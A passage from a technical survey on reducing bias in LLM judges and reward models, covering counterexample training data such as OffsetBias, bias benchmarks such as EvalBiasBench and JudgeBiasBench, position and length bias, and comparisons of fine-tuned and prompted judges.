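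Filtering by difficulty can increase the share of labelling errors. Suppose the supposedly wrong answer is fine in 50 of 1,000 candidate pairs. Good judges will often disagree with those labels, so the filter will classify those pairs as difficult and keep them. If it removes 600 correctly labelled pairs and no others, the share of errors rises from 5% to 12.5%. Zeng and colleagues could correct such errors by hand, but Park and colleagues relied on GPT-4's checks.

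The new pairs joined about 268,000 ordinary examples, of which only about 72,000 compare two answers and the rest score a single answer. OffsetBias therefore makes up 3% of all the examples but more than 10% of the comparisons.

A small share like this can have a large effect because log loss corrects large errors more strongly. Suppose a judge gives the longer answer a 90% chance of winning. The prediction is off by 10 percentage points if the longer answer is better and by 90 points if it is worse, as in most OffsetBias pairs, so the training signal on the verdict is nine times as strong in the second case.

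### What the new pairs changed

Park and colleagues trained their 8B judge with and without the OffsetBias pairs. With the pairs, average accuracy on LLMBar's four misleading subsets rose from 63.7% to 76.3%, and agreement with human labels on MT-Bench rose from 73.7% to 77.9%.

They also wrote EvalBiasBench, a test for particular biases. To find the biases, they looked at errors that six judges made on existing benchmarks, guessed at the causes, and tested each guess on more examples. They kept six explanations that held for most judges and rejected others, including a preference for bullet points. They then selected, edited or wrote 80 pairs of answers, until they all agreed on which answer was right and that the wrong one showed the intended bias. Outside the length category, they kept the longer answer less than twice as long as the other so that length wouldn't affect the results.

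The table gives accuracy in percent. Each pair counts twice because the judge sees it in both orders.

| Bias | What the wrong answer does | Verdicts | Before training | Ordinary data | With OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Says more | 34 | 23.5 | 76.5 | 85.3 |
| Concreteness | Cites sources, figures or technical terms | 28 | 53.6 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| Empty reference | Makes up content for a text the user forgot to include | 26 | 61.5 | 34.6 | 92.3 |
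| Content continuation | Continues the user's text instead of doing the task | 24 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 95.8 |
| Nested instruction | Answers a question inside the user's text | 24 | 41.7 | 29.2 | 50.0 |
| Familiar knowledge | Repeats something well known that doesn't fit the task | 24 | 58.3 | 75.0 | 83.3 |
| All | | 160 | 51.2 | 66.3 | 85.0 |

Most of the improvement on length came from the ordinary data, which raised the number of correct verdicts from 8 to 26 out of 34. OffsetBias added only three more. This is surprising if ordinary preference data makes judges favour long answers. Park and colleagues' mixture may have been less skewed toward length than other judges' training sets. They also told the judge in the training prompt that an answer shouldn't contain more than the instruction asks for, and the judge may have learned to apply that rule.

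OffsetBias produced 30 more correct verdicts overall, half of them in the empty-reference category. In that category, the ordinary data had lowered the judge's score from 16 correct verdicts out of 26 to 9, and OffsetBias raised it to 24. The total gain is unlikely to be due to sampling chance, but most individual categories gained only two to five verdicts.

### Fewer flips without more swapping

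The new pairs also made the judge less sensitive to order. Average consistency across LLMBar, HHH Alignment and MT-Bench rose from 79.5% to 89.0%, so nearly half of the order-dependent verdicts disappeared. Swapping can't explain the difference because both judges trained on both orders of every pair.

Park and colleagues also trained judges with only one type of new pair. The table gives accuracy, then consistency, both in percent. The accuracy figures for ordinary data alone pool the results they report for each subset.

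| Training data | LLMBar | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data alone | 69.1 / 82.6 | 84.6 / 83.7 | 76.2 / 78.6 |
| With off-topic pairs | 77.6 / 88.1 | 83.3 / 93.7 | 77.1 / 80.7 |
| With erroneous pairs | 67.2 / 79.2 | 88.5 / 89.6 | 80.1 / 86.7 |
| With both | 81.4 / 91.9 | 88.7 / 90.0 | 80.5 / 88.4 |

Removing the off-topic pairs from the full mixture lowered consistency on LLMBar by 12.7 points, compared with 3.4 points for removing the swaps. On MT-Bench, the erroneous pairs mattered more.

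One explanation is that some position bias is guessing on hard pairs. Let d be how strongly the judge favours answer A for its content, and b how strongly it favours whichever answer comes first. A wins in first place if d + b is above zero, and in second place if d − b is above zero. The verdict therefore changes with the order only when

|d| < |b|

Swapping the training pairs is meant to reduce b. Training on difficult wrong answers can help by increasing the size of d, even if b stays the same.

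The MT-Bench results fit this explanation. The accuracy and consistency figures imply that OffsetBias raised the share of pairs the judge got right in both orders from about 65% to 75%, while the share it got wrong in both orders rose only from 13% to 14%. If the judge had become more consistent without getting better at recognising the right answer, the two shares should have risen by similar amounts.

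Consistency can also rise without better judgment. On HHH Alignment, adding only the off-topic pairs raised the judge's consistency by ten points, but its accuracy fell slightly. The share of pairs it got wrong in both orders rose from about 7% to 14%.

Zarei and colleagues also suggest that judges choose by position when they can't see a clear difference in quality. When judges compared summaries of equal length, allowing ties and having them reflect on each criterion separately reduced order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65%. But the pairs with order-dependent verdicts were only slightly more similar than the others, averaging 0.876 against 0.868. These scores measure similarity of content, though, and two similar summaries can differ in quality if one contains a serious error.

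A judge that is "guessing" is better described as having a steady lean toward one position, which decides the verdict when the content doesn't settle it. When the article came first in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders 52 times as often as the second. Random choices would favour each position about equally.

### Tests built like the training data

The gains on LLMBar may be inflated because the off-topic method copies the way Zeng and colleagues built part of the test. A judge could learn to detect answers to altered instructions without getting much better at judging other mistakes.

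Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) started with JudgeLM's data and a 7B Vicuna model in *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation*. For a sample of 20,000 examples, they looked for a similar but different instruction in the same dataset and used its answer as a wrong answer to the original instruction. The best version also included answers that resembled the correct one. This contrastive training needs no newly written answers or labels.

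The table compares accuracy with and without the added wrong answers on each part of LLMBar, in percent.

| Part of LLMBar | Where the wrong answer comes from | Park: without | Park: with | Zhou: without | Zhou: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor (134 pairs) | A similar instruction in the same dataset | 64.2 | 81.0 | 25.0 | 65.7 |
| GPTInst (92) | An instruction altered by GPT-4 | 73.4 | 91.8 | 23.9 | 72.8 |
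| Manual (46) | Zeng and colleagues | 57.6 | 71.7 | 29.3 | 39.1 |
| GPTOut (47) | GPT-4, when asked for a bad answer | 59.6 | 60.6 | 48.9 | 39.4 |
| Natural (100) | Existing preference data | 81.5 | 86.5 | 71.5 | 69.0 |

In both experiments, the largest gains were on Neighbor and GPTInst, the two parts built from similar instructions. Zhou and colleagues' average accuracy over all five parts rose from 39.7% to 57.2%, but accuracy fell on GPTOut and Natural. Park and colleagues' judge improved on Natural, but on GPTOut it got only one more of the 94 verdicts right, even though thousands of its training pairs contained faulty answers that GPT-4 had written on request. So training on pairs similar to the test pairs doesn't guarantee a gain.

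Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the wrong answers needed to be more polished. They trained a classifier to recognise polished answers and used it to choose among the candidates, which lowered average accuracy from 54.8% to 47.1%. The classifier was given the answer without the question, so it may have been a poor measure of polish. Still, the result suggests that the close match between instructions was more useful than polished writing.

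*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) tested altered instructions in a larger experiment with more varied data. It trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on about 20,000 reasoning prompts from users. Mixtral answered each prompt, then wrote a similar prompt and answered that too. The second answer served as the wrong answer to the original prompt.

The judge also wrote its own training judgments, except in the first round, when Mixtral wrote them. For each pair, the model wrote 15 judgments, and the researchers kept one with the right verdict or dropped the pair if no judgment had it. They then fine-tuned the original Llama model on the selected judgments and used the fine-tuned model to write the next set. After five rounds, accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of tests for judges and reward models, had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%.

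Most of that gain came from two of RewardBench's four categories. Accuracy rose from 69.2% to 91.5% on safety and from 58.9% to 84.2% on difficult chat questions. The chat result has the same weakness as before, because most of those questions come from LLMBar. On MT-Bench, agreement with people rose by only about one point, from 77.8% to 78.9%.

HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings, provides a more independent test. Accuracy on it, averaged over both orders, rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, and consistent accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.6%. These figures imply that, when the order was swapped, about 18% of verdicts changed before training and about 21% afterwards. Some of these changes may be due to random sampling of the judgments, but unlike the judge trained with OffsetBias, this one showed no sign of becoming less sensitive to order.

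Wang and colleagues also tried asking a model directly for a bad answer. After one round, this gave 80.7% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 83.8% for altered instructions. Zeng and colleagues had found that when they asked GPT-4 for a subtly bad answer, it usually wrote either a correct one or an obviously wrong one. Park and colleagues also made direct requests, and their erroneous pairs improved accuracy on both HHH Alignment and MT-Bench, possibly because they used detailed prompts and filtering.

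Whitehouse and colleagues reused the altered-instruction method for 17,000 of J1's 22,000 training pairs. The other 5,000 come from maths problems for which a model's own solution was wrong. Models make natural mistakes in maths that can be labelled reliably, so nobody has to insert errors deliberately.

### The risk of the opposite bias

Park and colleagues warn that a collection of counterexamples has its own bias. In most OffsetBias pairs the longer answer loses, and GPT-4 wrote 88% of the losing answers. A judge trained only on these pairs could do well by preferring short answers or rejecting GPT-4's style. Park and colleagues therefore recommend adding the pairs to ordinary preference data instead of using them alone.

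Their generative judge doesn't seem to have overcorrected much, since its agreement with people on MT-Bench improved. But when they added OffsetBias to a reward model, its accuracy on EvalBiasBench's 24 familiar-knowledge pairs fell from 91.7% to 58.3%, or from 22 correct verdicts to 14. Its accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions fell slightly, from 99.4% to 97.2%.

Removing all influence of style would make a judge's choices worse because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, people reasonably value detail and fluency. Training on counterexamples may also leave some biases in place. Reward models trained on the Skywork collection, which includes OffsetBias, still disagreed with most human annotators on over half of the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues had altered to add jargon or vague claims.

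A similar remedy for judges that check answers against a reference carries a different risk, that the judge becomes too strict. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, wanted a judge that would reject answers with no real content, such as a lone colon or the word "Solution". They took 20,000 questions from an existing training set, had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. A typical first sentence is a statement that solving the problem requires finding two sets and their intersection. They labelled these sentences as wrong answers and added them to the 160,000 ordinary examples.

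The table shows how often three judges based on the same 7B model accepted ten contentless answers across five benchmarks. Another team trained the judge that used only ordinary examples.

| Judge | Average accepted | Highest rate for any answer and benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained on ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Trained with the added fragments | 0.1% | 2.9% |

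As with the length results in EvalBiasBench, ordinary training removed most of the errors. Training on the fragments then removed most of those that remained. Zhao and colleagues had made sure that none of the ten test answers appeared among the fragments.

Adding 20,000 wrong answers to the training data barely changed the judge's performance on normal answers, although it could have made the judge reject too many good ones. Its kappa with human verdicts was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the judge trained only on ordinary examples. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5% on VerifyBench, a test of judging with references, and rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on the harder version.

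## Adding a chosen bias to response pairs

Park and colleagues specified the error in each wrong answer but let the misleading features come from GPT-4's usual style. Developers can also choose a misleading feature, such as a false citation or a bold heading, and add it to a response. Zhou and colleagues do this both in their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, and in the data they use to train judges.

### Bias and plain error

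A judge can pick the wrong answer without being biased. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, an answer claims that the square root of 36 is 7 because 7 times 7 equals 36. A judge that accepts this has failed to check the arithmetic, and the answer's length and layout may not have influenced it.

Zhou and colleagues separate the two kinds of failure by what the verdict depends on. Let Q be how well each answer does the task, Z the features of the answers that have nothing to do with the task, and C the surrounding context. In practice,

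verdict = f(Q, Z, C)

although only Q should matter. A judge is biased if changing Z or C shifts its verdicts systematically while Q stays the same. If it misjudges Q because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly, that is an error.

By this definition, the familiar-knowledge category in Park and colleagues' EvalBiasBench measures errors. In one pair, the question is what a speaker means by being too shy and keeping "the ice there". The wrong answer explains the usual idiom, breaking the ice, in which someone overcomes their nerves.

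The distinction is less clear in practice. A judge that recognises a well-known phrase and overlooks the rest makes a predictable mistake, much as a biased judge does. Some of the supposedly irrelevant features also affect quality; for example, a made-up citation is a fault in itself.

### Twelve features and how to add them

For each type of bias, Zhou and colleagues drew 500 pairs with human preferences from HelpSteer3-Preference. The table gives the number left after checking.

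| Group | Bias | What the test adds | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Length | More words | 291 |
| | Authority | Citations or named sources | 380 |
| | Formatting ("beauty") | Headings and bold text | 304 |
| | Assertiveness | Confident wording | 351 |
| | Sycophancy | Agreement with the user, or flattery | 295 |
| | Sentiment | Emotional tone | 397 |
| | Concreteness | Figures and technical terms | 362 |
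| Context | Bandwagon | A claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 500 |
| | Superficial reflection | A phrase about stopping to think, placed between the answers | 500 |
| Presentation | Position | The worse answer moves to first place | 500 |
| Diversity | Gender | A statement such as "I am a woman" | 327 |
| | Race | A statement such as "I am black" | 297 |

For each of the seven superficial features, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites both answers. It adds the feature to the worse answer and weakens or removes it in the better one, changing as little else as possible. In the authority version of the decimals example, the wrong answer cites volume 4 of an invented work, *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*.

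The context and position tests do not change the wording of either answer. In the reflection test, the better answer comes first, and the added phrase makes the second look like a considered correction. The identity tests put the identity statement before the better answer, so a prejudiced judge may choose the worse one. Except in the length test, Zhou and colleagues used only pairs in which the worse answer was at most twice as long as the better one.

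Rewriting can accidentally change which answer is better. Zhou and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the rewritten pairs and the identity pairs again, and kept only those on which it agreed with the original human preference. This removed 42% of the length pairs and 21% of the sentiment pairs. Two doctoral students then examined 100 of the remaining rewritten pairs. They found the intended feature in 95 and judged that the originally preferred answer was still better in 97.

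The filter seems to remove more than bad rewrites. It removed 35% of the gender pairs and 41% of the race pairs, where the only change was a short added statement. Either Gemini's choice already differed from the human label, or the statement changed its choice. In the second case, the filter discards pairs that would expose a biased judge.

Removing pairs because of disagreement with the human labels would make the remaining pairs easier. Before Zhou and colleagues added any bias, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right on 74.0% of the unfiltered bandwagon pairs and on 79.3% to 94.8% of the pairs in each of the nine filtered sets.

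### Training on the same features

Zhou and colleagues call their method bias-aware training. They build the data in four steps:

1. Take a question with a good and a bad answer from an existing preference collection, and pick a bias type at random.
2. For a superficial feature or an identity cue, have GPT-4o write a new wrong answer. It should look plausible, contain a subtle error and display the feature prominently. The good answer stays as it was. For context and position, change the prompt in the same way as in the tests.
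3. Have GPT-4o check that the good answer is still better, and discard the pair if it isn't. This removed 11.9% of the generated examples.
4. Mix the perturbed pairs with ordinary ones, at a ratio of one to four for the main generative judge.

In one example that passed the check, a user asks for 2 plus 2 "but spooky". The good answer says 4 in a spooky voice, and the added answer says the result is undoubtedly 666. In a discarded example, a user wants to argue, and the good answer offers a civil debate and asks for a topic. GPT-4o was meant to write a wrong answer with attractive formatting, but it wrote a useful guide to arguing well.

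GPT-4o was checking its own work, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the check with Qwen3-235B, which agreed on 83.7% of the examples. If Qwen also kept about 88% of them, the two models would agree 79% of the time by chance, so kappa would be only about 0.22. The human check is better evidence. The same two students found that the good answer was still better in 96 of 100 training examples. The intended feature was present in 87 of the 100, but in only 10 of the 14 concreteness examples.

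Training then has two stages. The first is a short round of supervised fine-tuning on 100 examples per bias type, with reasoning written by GPT-4o. The second uses GRPO, with four judgments per prompt. The reward is 1 for the right verdict, with 0.5 deducted for a badly formatted one.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent. The JudgeBench column shows consistent accuracy.

| Training | Original pairs | Perturbed pairs | BSR | JudgeBench |
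|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 | 37.1 |
| Supervised stage only | 72.8 | 60.8 | 26.4 | 41.4 |
| Both stages, no perturbed pairs | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 53.4 |
| OffsetBias, supervised | 74.8 | 66.9 | 20.5 | 51.4 |
| GRPO only, with perturbed pairs | 71.7 | 76.5 | 12.7 | 49.1 |
| Both stages, with perturbed pairs | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 49.7 |

The full method cuts BSR by 16.1 points, of which 6.2 come from ordinary pairs and 9.9 from perturbed pairs. The supervised stage barely changes BSR on its own, but adding it before GRPO lowers BSR by about two points.

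Zhou and colleagues trained the OffsetBias judge with supervised fine-tuning only, so it differs from their own judge in both data and algorithm, and comparing the two isn't a fair test of the data. Their reward model experiments are a fairer test because they use the same Qwen model and loss function. BSR was 33.3% after training on ordinary data, 29.6% with OffsetBias and 14.4% with the perturbed pairs, which suggests that the data matter a great deal. However, the perturbed pairs cover the same 12 biases as the test, whereas Park and colleagues built OffsetBias without that list.

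Adding the perturbed pairs lowered the JudgeBench score from 53.4% to 49.7%, a difference of 13 pairs out of 350. That could be chance in a single run, but Zhou and colleagues also trained eight variants with perturbed pairs, changing the teacher, the reward, the training stages or the data mix. All nine judges trained with perturbed pairs scored below 53.4% on JudgeBench (40.6% to 51.7%), and their BSR was between 10.8% and 15.1%, well below the 20.7% without perturbed pairs. The improvement in BSR and the drop in JudgeBench score therefore both look real, although the size of the drop is uncertain.

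Raising the ratio of perturbed to ordinary pairs from 1:4 to 1:1 made BSR slightly worse, at 11.9%. Agreement on RMB, another general test of judges, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that too many perturbed pairs dilute the information about quality and make the judge more likely to overfit to the added features.

### A judge that does better when misled

The fully trained judge is right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the perturbed ones. This is odd, because the added features should mislead it or, at best, make no difference. All nine judges trained on perturbed pairs during GRPO are more accurate on the perturbed pairs than on the originals, by 0.2 to 8.9 points, while all the judges trained without them during GRPO are less accurate.

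The changes in individual verdicts make the difference clearer. Zhou and colleagues report counts for the untrained judge, and the percentages give approximate counts for the other two judges.

| Training | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 886 | 416 |
| Both stages, no perturbed pairs | about 680 | about 310 |
| Both stages, with perturbed pairs | about 350 | about 590 |

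BSR is calculated from only the first column, which shows a large improvement. But the second column rose as well, and adding the misleading features corrected nearly half of the trained judge's original mistakes.

The judge may have learned to penalise superficial features. In the perturbed training pairs, such a feature always marks the wrong answer, so a judge can earn the reward by rejecting whichever answer has it. This is an inference. Zhou and colleagues treat the high accuracy on perturbed pairs as a sign of robustness and don't report testing whether the bias had reversed.

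An example shows why their test can't distinguish the two. Suppose a judge compares 100 plain pairs. Based on content alone, it strongly favours the better answer on 60 and slightly favours it on 15. It slightly favours the worse answer on another 15 and strongly favours it on 10, so it is right on 75. Now suppose that adding a citation to one answer in each pair can reverse only the slight preferences. The table gives the number of correct verdicts.

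| Attitude to citations | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likes them | 60 | 90 |
| Ignores them | 75 | 75 |
| Penalises them | 90 | 60 |

With the citation on the worse answer, BSR is 20% for the judge that likes citations and zero for the other two. The judge that penalises citations can be identified only from the right-hand column, where its BSR is 20%. Average accuracy over the two columns is 75% for all three judges, so the useful measure is the gap between the columns.

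Another possible explanation for the trained judge's gain is that the perturbed pairs are easier. Rewriting can add errors to the worse answer, and the filter kept only pairs that Gemini judged correctly after the change. Biased judges wouldn't benefit much from this because the added feature would still draw them to the wrong answer. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a similar BSR of 10.2%, lost about two points on the perturbed pairs, so easier pairs probably don't explain the whole gain.

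A new bias toward the second answer could also contribute, since the position test moves the better answer from first place to second. But it can't be the full explanation, because Zhou and colleagues' reward models show the same pattern, and they score each answer separately, so order can't affect them. Their accuracy rose from 75.5% on the original pairs to 80.5% on the perturbed ones for the Qwen version, and from 77.2% to 83.7% for the Llama version.

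The identity tests could help show whether the trained judges learned to penalise identity statements. GPT-4o put these statements in the wrong answer in the training pairs, but they appear in the better answer in the tests. A judge that had learned to penalise them would do badly on the gender and race pairs, and would have the prejudice these tests are meant to detect. Zhou and colleagues publish only pooled results for the trained judges, which could hide a poor result on the identity pairs because they make up just 14% of the total. A BSR of 40% on those pairs and 6% on the rest would average about 10.8%.

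### When one-sided training backfires

An experiment with multiple-choice questions gives direct evidence that one-sided data can cause this problem. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on questions that included a claim such as "90% of people choose X". In one version of the training data, the claim always pointed to a wrong option, and in another it was right half the time. The table gives the percentage of test answers that stayed the same when the claim was added.

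| Training | Claim supports the wrong option | Claim supports the right option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 90.4 |
| Claim always wrong | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Claim right half the time | 80.0 | 89.7 |

A test with only wrong claims would have favoured the one-sided version. That model had learned to reject the majority's choice, so its answers became much less stable when the majority was right. Balanced training kept most of the benefit without this harm. *Treat Bias as Noise*, a later abstract of the work, describes the aim as teaching models to treat cues as unreliable, neither following nor rejecting them.

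Balanced examples may not be enough if the reward is lopsided. Wang and colleagues give a correct answer 1 point, plus a bonus g if the claim was wrong. Following a wrong claim costs g, and answering wrongly despite a right claim costs h. Consider a model with no idea which of two options is correct. Leaving aside the separate reward for format, its average reward is

(1 + g − h) / 2 if it goes against the claim

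(1 − g) / 2 if it follows the claim

Going against the claim is the better strategy unless h is at least twice g. This might explain why balanced training left the model slightly biased against options with irrelevant information attached, a type of cue absent from training. Before training, the model strongly favored the option this information supported, and its accuracy was 45.9% when that option was wrong and 78.8% when it was right. After balanced training, those accuracies were 85.0% and 77.5%.

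Balanced cues can also remove a sensitivity that the model already had. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, used GRPO to train models that rate the quality of images from 1 to 5. They added a preliminary rating of either 4.50 or 1.50 to each prompt. Before training, the higher number raised the model's rating of the same image by 0.82 points on average. Training with shuffled numbers reduced this effect to 0.007 points, while training with the higher number on the better images about 90% of the time increased it to 1.37.

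The models also learned to use meaningless cues. In another version, the prompt repeated a neutral sentence eight times for most good images and gave it once for most bad ones. The trained model's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.891 when the test kept this pattern and 0.594 when the pattern was reversed. The model trained on shuffled lengths scored 0.822 and 0.825 on the same two tests. GRPO can therefore create a bias from a feature that isn't persuasive, as long as it predicts the reward.

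A similar reversal has appeared in reward models for text, though the experiments above didn't involve judges comparing two written answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) paired wrong answers to school maths questions with right answers of similar length. They then padded the right answers, raising their average length from 171 words to 477. A model without length bias should pick the right answers equally often whether or not they are padded.

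An older reward model preferred the padded version, as expected. Several newer ones preferred the shorter version, and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a verbose right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can create a bias against long answers. The newer models come from families that include Skywork-Reward-V2, which has some of the lowest length BSRs in JudgeBiasBench. A test that lengthens only the worse answer can't detect a bias against long answers.

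### Testing length in both directions

In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) test both directions with M-JudgeBench, a benchmark of questions about images. One set pairs a short, correct solution with a long, wrong one, and another set does the reverse. The solutions come from several models and are classed as correct or wrong by their final answers.

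The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-5 without its thinking mode and for two sizes of Qwen3-VL. "Ordinary data" means about 142,000 existing preference pairs. "Mixed-length data" means 13,000 new pairs that combine long and short solutions in different ways.

| Judge | Training | Short one correct | Long one correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Prompted only | 42.2 | 76.9 | 59.5 |
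| Qwen 4B | Prompted only | 76.9 | 40.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen 4B | Ordinary data | 97.9 | 6.5 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 4B | Ordinary and mixed-length data together | 96.6 | 16.0 | 56.3 |
| Qwen 4B | Ordinary data, then reinforcement learning on both | 80.3 | 41.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 8B | Prompted only | 65.2 | 52.0 | 58.6 |
| Qwen 8B | Ordinary data | 90.2 | 26.8 | 58.5 |
| Qwen 8B | Ordinary and mixed-length data together | 83.7 | 40.6 | 62.2 |
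| Qwen 8B | Ordinary data, then reinforcement learning on both | 73.2 | 51.4 | 62.3 |

After ordinary training, the 4B judge picks the short solution nearly every time. It would therefore look almost perfect on a test where the long solution is always wrong, even though its average accuracy is close to chance. Chen and colleagues don't explain why ordinary data had this effect. The evaluation prompt included an instruction not to prefer longer reasoning by default, which may have pushed the trained model further toward short solutions.

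Reinforcement learning with the mixed-length data reversed most of this shift. For the 4B model, the gap between the two sets had grown from 37 to 91 points, then fell to 38. For the 8B model, it had grown from 13 to 63, then fell to 22. Neither judge ended up less biased than it started, although both became somewhat more accurate on average. The two sets don't use matched versions of the same questions, so a difference in difficulty may explain part of any gap.

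The same judge can also favor shorter responses in some comparisons and longer ones in others. In a third set, a bare correct answer such as "Final Answer: X" competes with a full but wrong chain of reasoning. The 4B judge trained on ordinary data picked the bare answer only 4.7% of the time, although it nearly always preferred short reasoning to long reasoning. It may penalize missing reasoning more than length. Some of these mistakes are probably ordinary errors rather than bias, because Chen and colleagues used questions that all their answering models had got wrong. Training with the mixed-length data raised the figure to 25.8%, and adding that data during reinforcement learning instead raised it to 32.4%.

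Many tests still add the biasing feature only to the wrong answer. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds invented citations to wrong answers and compares professionally formatted wrong answers with plain correct ones. A judge that rejects any answer with citations or headings would do well on both tests.

A test that pushes a judge toward both verdicts can still miss a fault if it uses only false claims. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) measures how often a false claim of authority changes a judge's correct "pass" to "fail", and how often it changes a correct "fail" to "pass". This shows whether it is easier to make the judge too strict or too lenient. But the test would also need true claims to detect a judge that always does the opposite of what it is told, because such a judge would appear immune when every claim is false.

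Each direction of a bias needs its own test. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tests seven kinds of bias in judges that score single answers, using 31,500 altered answers for each of two opposite versions of the features, and finds that the effects are strongly asymmetric.

### Balanced training pairs

Balanced data would do for these features what order-swap augmentation does for position. For citations, the training set would contain four kinds of pairs:

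| Better answer | Worse answer | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | With citations | Citations don't make an answer right |
| With citations | Plain | Citations don't make an answer wrong |
| With citations | With citations | Compare the content |
| Plain | Plain | Compare the content |

Pairs in which only the bad answer has the added feature, such as a citation, should be as common as pairs in which only the good answer has it, so that the feature doesn't predict the verdict. Bias-aware training adds many pairs of the first kind. The second kind is easy to make by adding the feature to the good answer alone. The addition must be accurate, because a made-up source would give the judge a legitimate reason to reject the answer.

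As with swapping, the balance has to hold within each type of question, not just overall. The same model should write or rewrite both answers in a pair. In Zhou and colleagues' perturbed pairs, GPT-4o wrote the new wrong answers but not the good answers they were paired with, so a judge could also learn to reject GPT-4o's style.

Chen and colleagues' mixed-length data come close to this design. For each question, a search procedure explores many lines of reasoning and collects short and long solutions, some correct and some wrong. Chen and colleagues pair correct solutions of each length with wrong solutions of each length. All the solutions come from the same model, and the wrong ones contain its natural mistakes, so nobody has to insert errors. However, the researchers don't report how many pairs of each kind they used, and they mixed the pairs with ordinary data that had pushed the judge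 strongly toward short solutions.

One-sided additions can still be useful when the ordinary data have the opposite imbalance. For example, in 100 pairs where only one answer has a list, the answer with the list might win 65, about the share in Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample. Adding 30 pairs in which the answer with the list is worse would balance the data at 65 wins and 65 losses. Adding 100 would make the list a sign of the worse answer, since the answer with the list would lose 135 of 200 pairs, or 67.5%.

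The right number of added examples therefore depends on how common the feature already is. The judge learns about length from every ordinary pair whose answers differ in length, so a few hundred extra examples may barely change what it learns. Statements such as "I am a woman" are probably rare in ordinary answers, so even a few one-sided examples could dominate what the judge learns about them. If Zhou and colleagues' judge did learn to penalise features, it most likely learned to penalise the rare ones.

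Balancing a feature also requires deciding when it is irrelevant. If the user asks for a table, the answer with a table is better for that reason, and the training labels should favor it. A claim that most people prefer one answer is harder to classify, because a real vote is informative. Training on claims that are right half the time teaches the judge to ignore real votes along with invented ones. This is sensible if whoever wrote the answer could also have written the claim, but it discards useful information if the developer collected the votes.

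## Fine-tuned judges compared with prompted judges

Developers who want a less biased judge can either fine-tune one or prompt a larger or newer general-purpose model. Fine-tuned judges compare well with prompted ones when the test resembles their training data, and they do better on position bias than on length or formatting bias. Most published comparisons are uneven, though, because they compare small fine-tuned judges from 2023 or 2024 with much larger models from 2025.

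### More consistent than the teacher

The best result for fine-tuning comes from JudgeLM's own validation set of 5,000 pairs, on which Zhu and colleagues compared the finished 33B judge with its teacher, GPT-4. The prompts contained no reference answer, and both judges date from 2023.

| Judge | Consistency | Bias toward first | Bias toward second | Delta bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 85.82% | 6.10% | 8.10% | 2.00 points |
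| JudgeLM-33B | 91.36% | 5.55% | 3.09% | 2.46 points |

JudgeLM changed its verdict on about 430 pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, while its teacher did so on about 710. JudgeLM's slightly higher delta bias means only that its changes were less evenly split between the two directions.

That test favored JudgeLM, whose training questions and answers came from the same sources. PandaLM's test set, which has human labels, is more independent. JudgeLM-33B agreed with those labels on 75.18% of pairs, GPT-4 on 66.47% and JudgeLM-7B on 65.07%. But Zhu and colleagues took GPT-4's figure from the PandaLM paper instead of running GPT-4 again, so differences in prompts or in the handling of ties may explain part of the gap.

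Park and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2024 with a newer prompted judge. The table includes results for their 8B judge and its untrained starting model. Consistency is the average over LLMBar, HHH Alignment and MT-Bench, and the LLMBar accuracies pool its five parts.

| Judge | Consistency | LLMBar accuracy | Agreement with people on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, prompted | 64.9% | 49.3% | 72.2% |
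| LLaMA-3-8B, trained on ordinary data | 79.5% | 69.1% | 73.7% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, trained with OffsetBias | 89.0% | 81.4% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), prompted | 85.9% | 84.0% | 80.8% |

The small trained judge was more consistent than GPT-4o but less accurate on both benchmarks, even though some of its training pairs resemble parts of LLMBar. It seems easier to train a small model to be consistent than to teach it the knowledge needed to pick the right answer.

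### Position bias

JudgeBiasBench allows a wider comparison of fine-tuned and prompted judges. In its position test, Zhou and colleagues move the better answer from first place to second. Consistent accuracy is the accuracy before the move multiplied by the share of correct verdicts that stay correct after it. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Type | Right with the better answer first | BSR after the swap | Right in both orders |
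|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | Fine-tuned | 51.6 | 31.5 | 35 |
| Auto-J-13B | Fine-tuned | 62.0 | 15.5 | 52 |
| Selene-8B | Fine-tuned | 71.6 | 15.1 | 61 |
| GPT-3.5 | Prompted | 83.0 | 52.8 | 39 |
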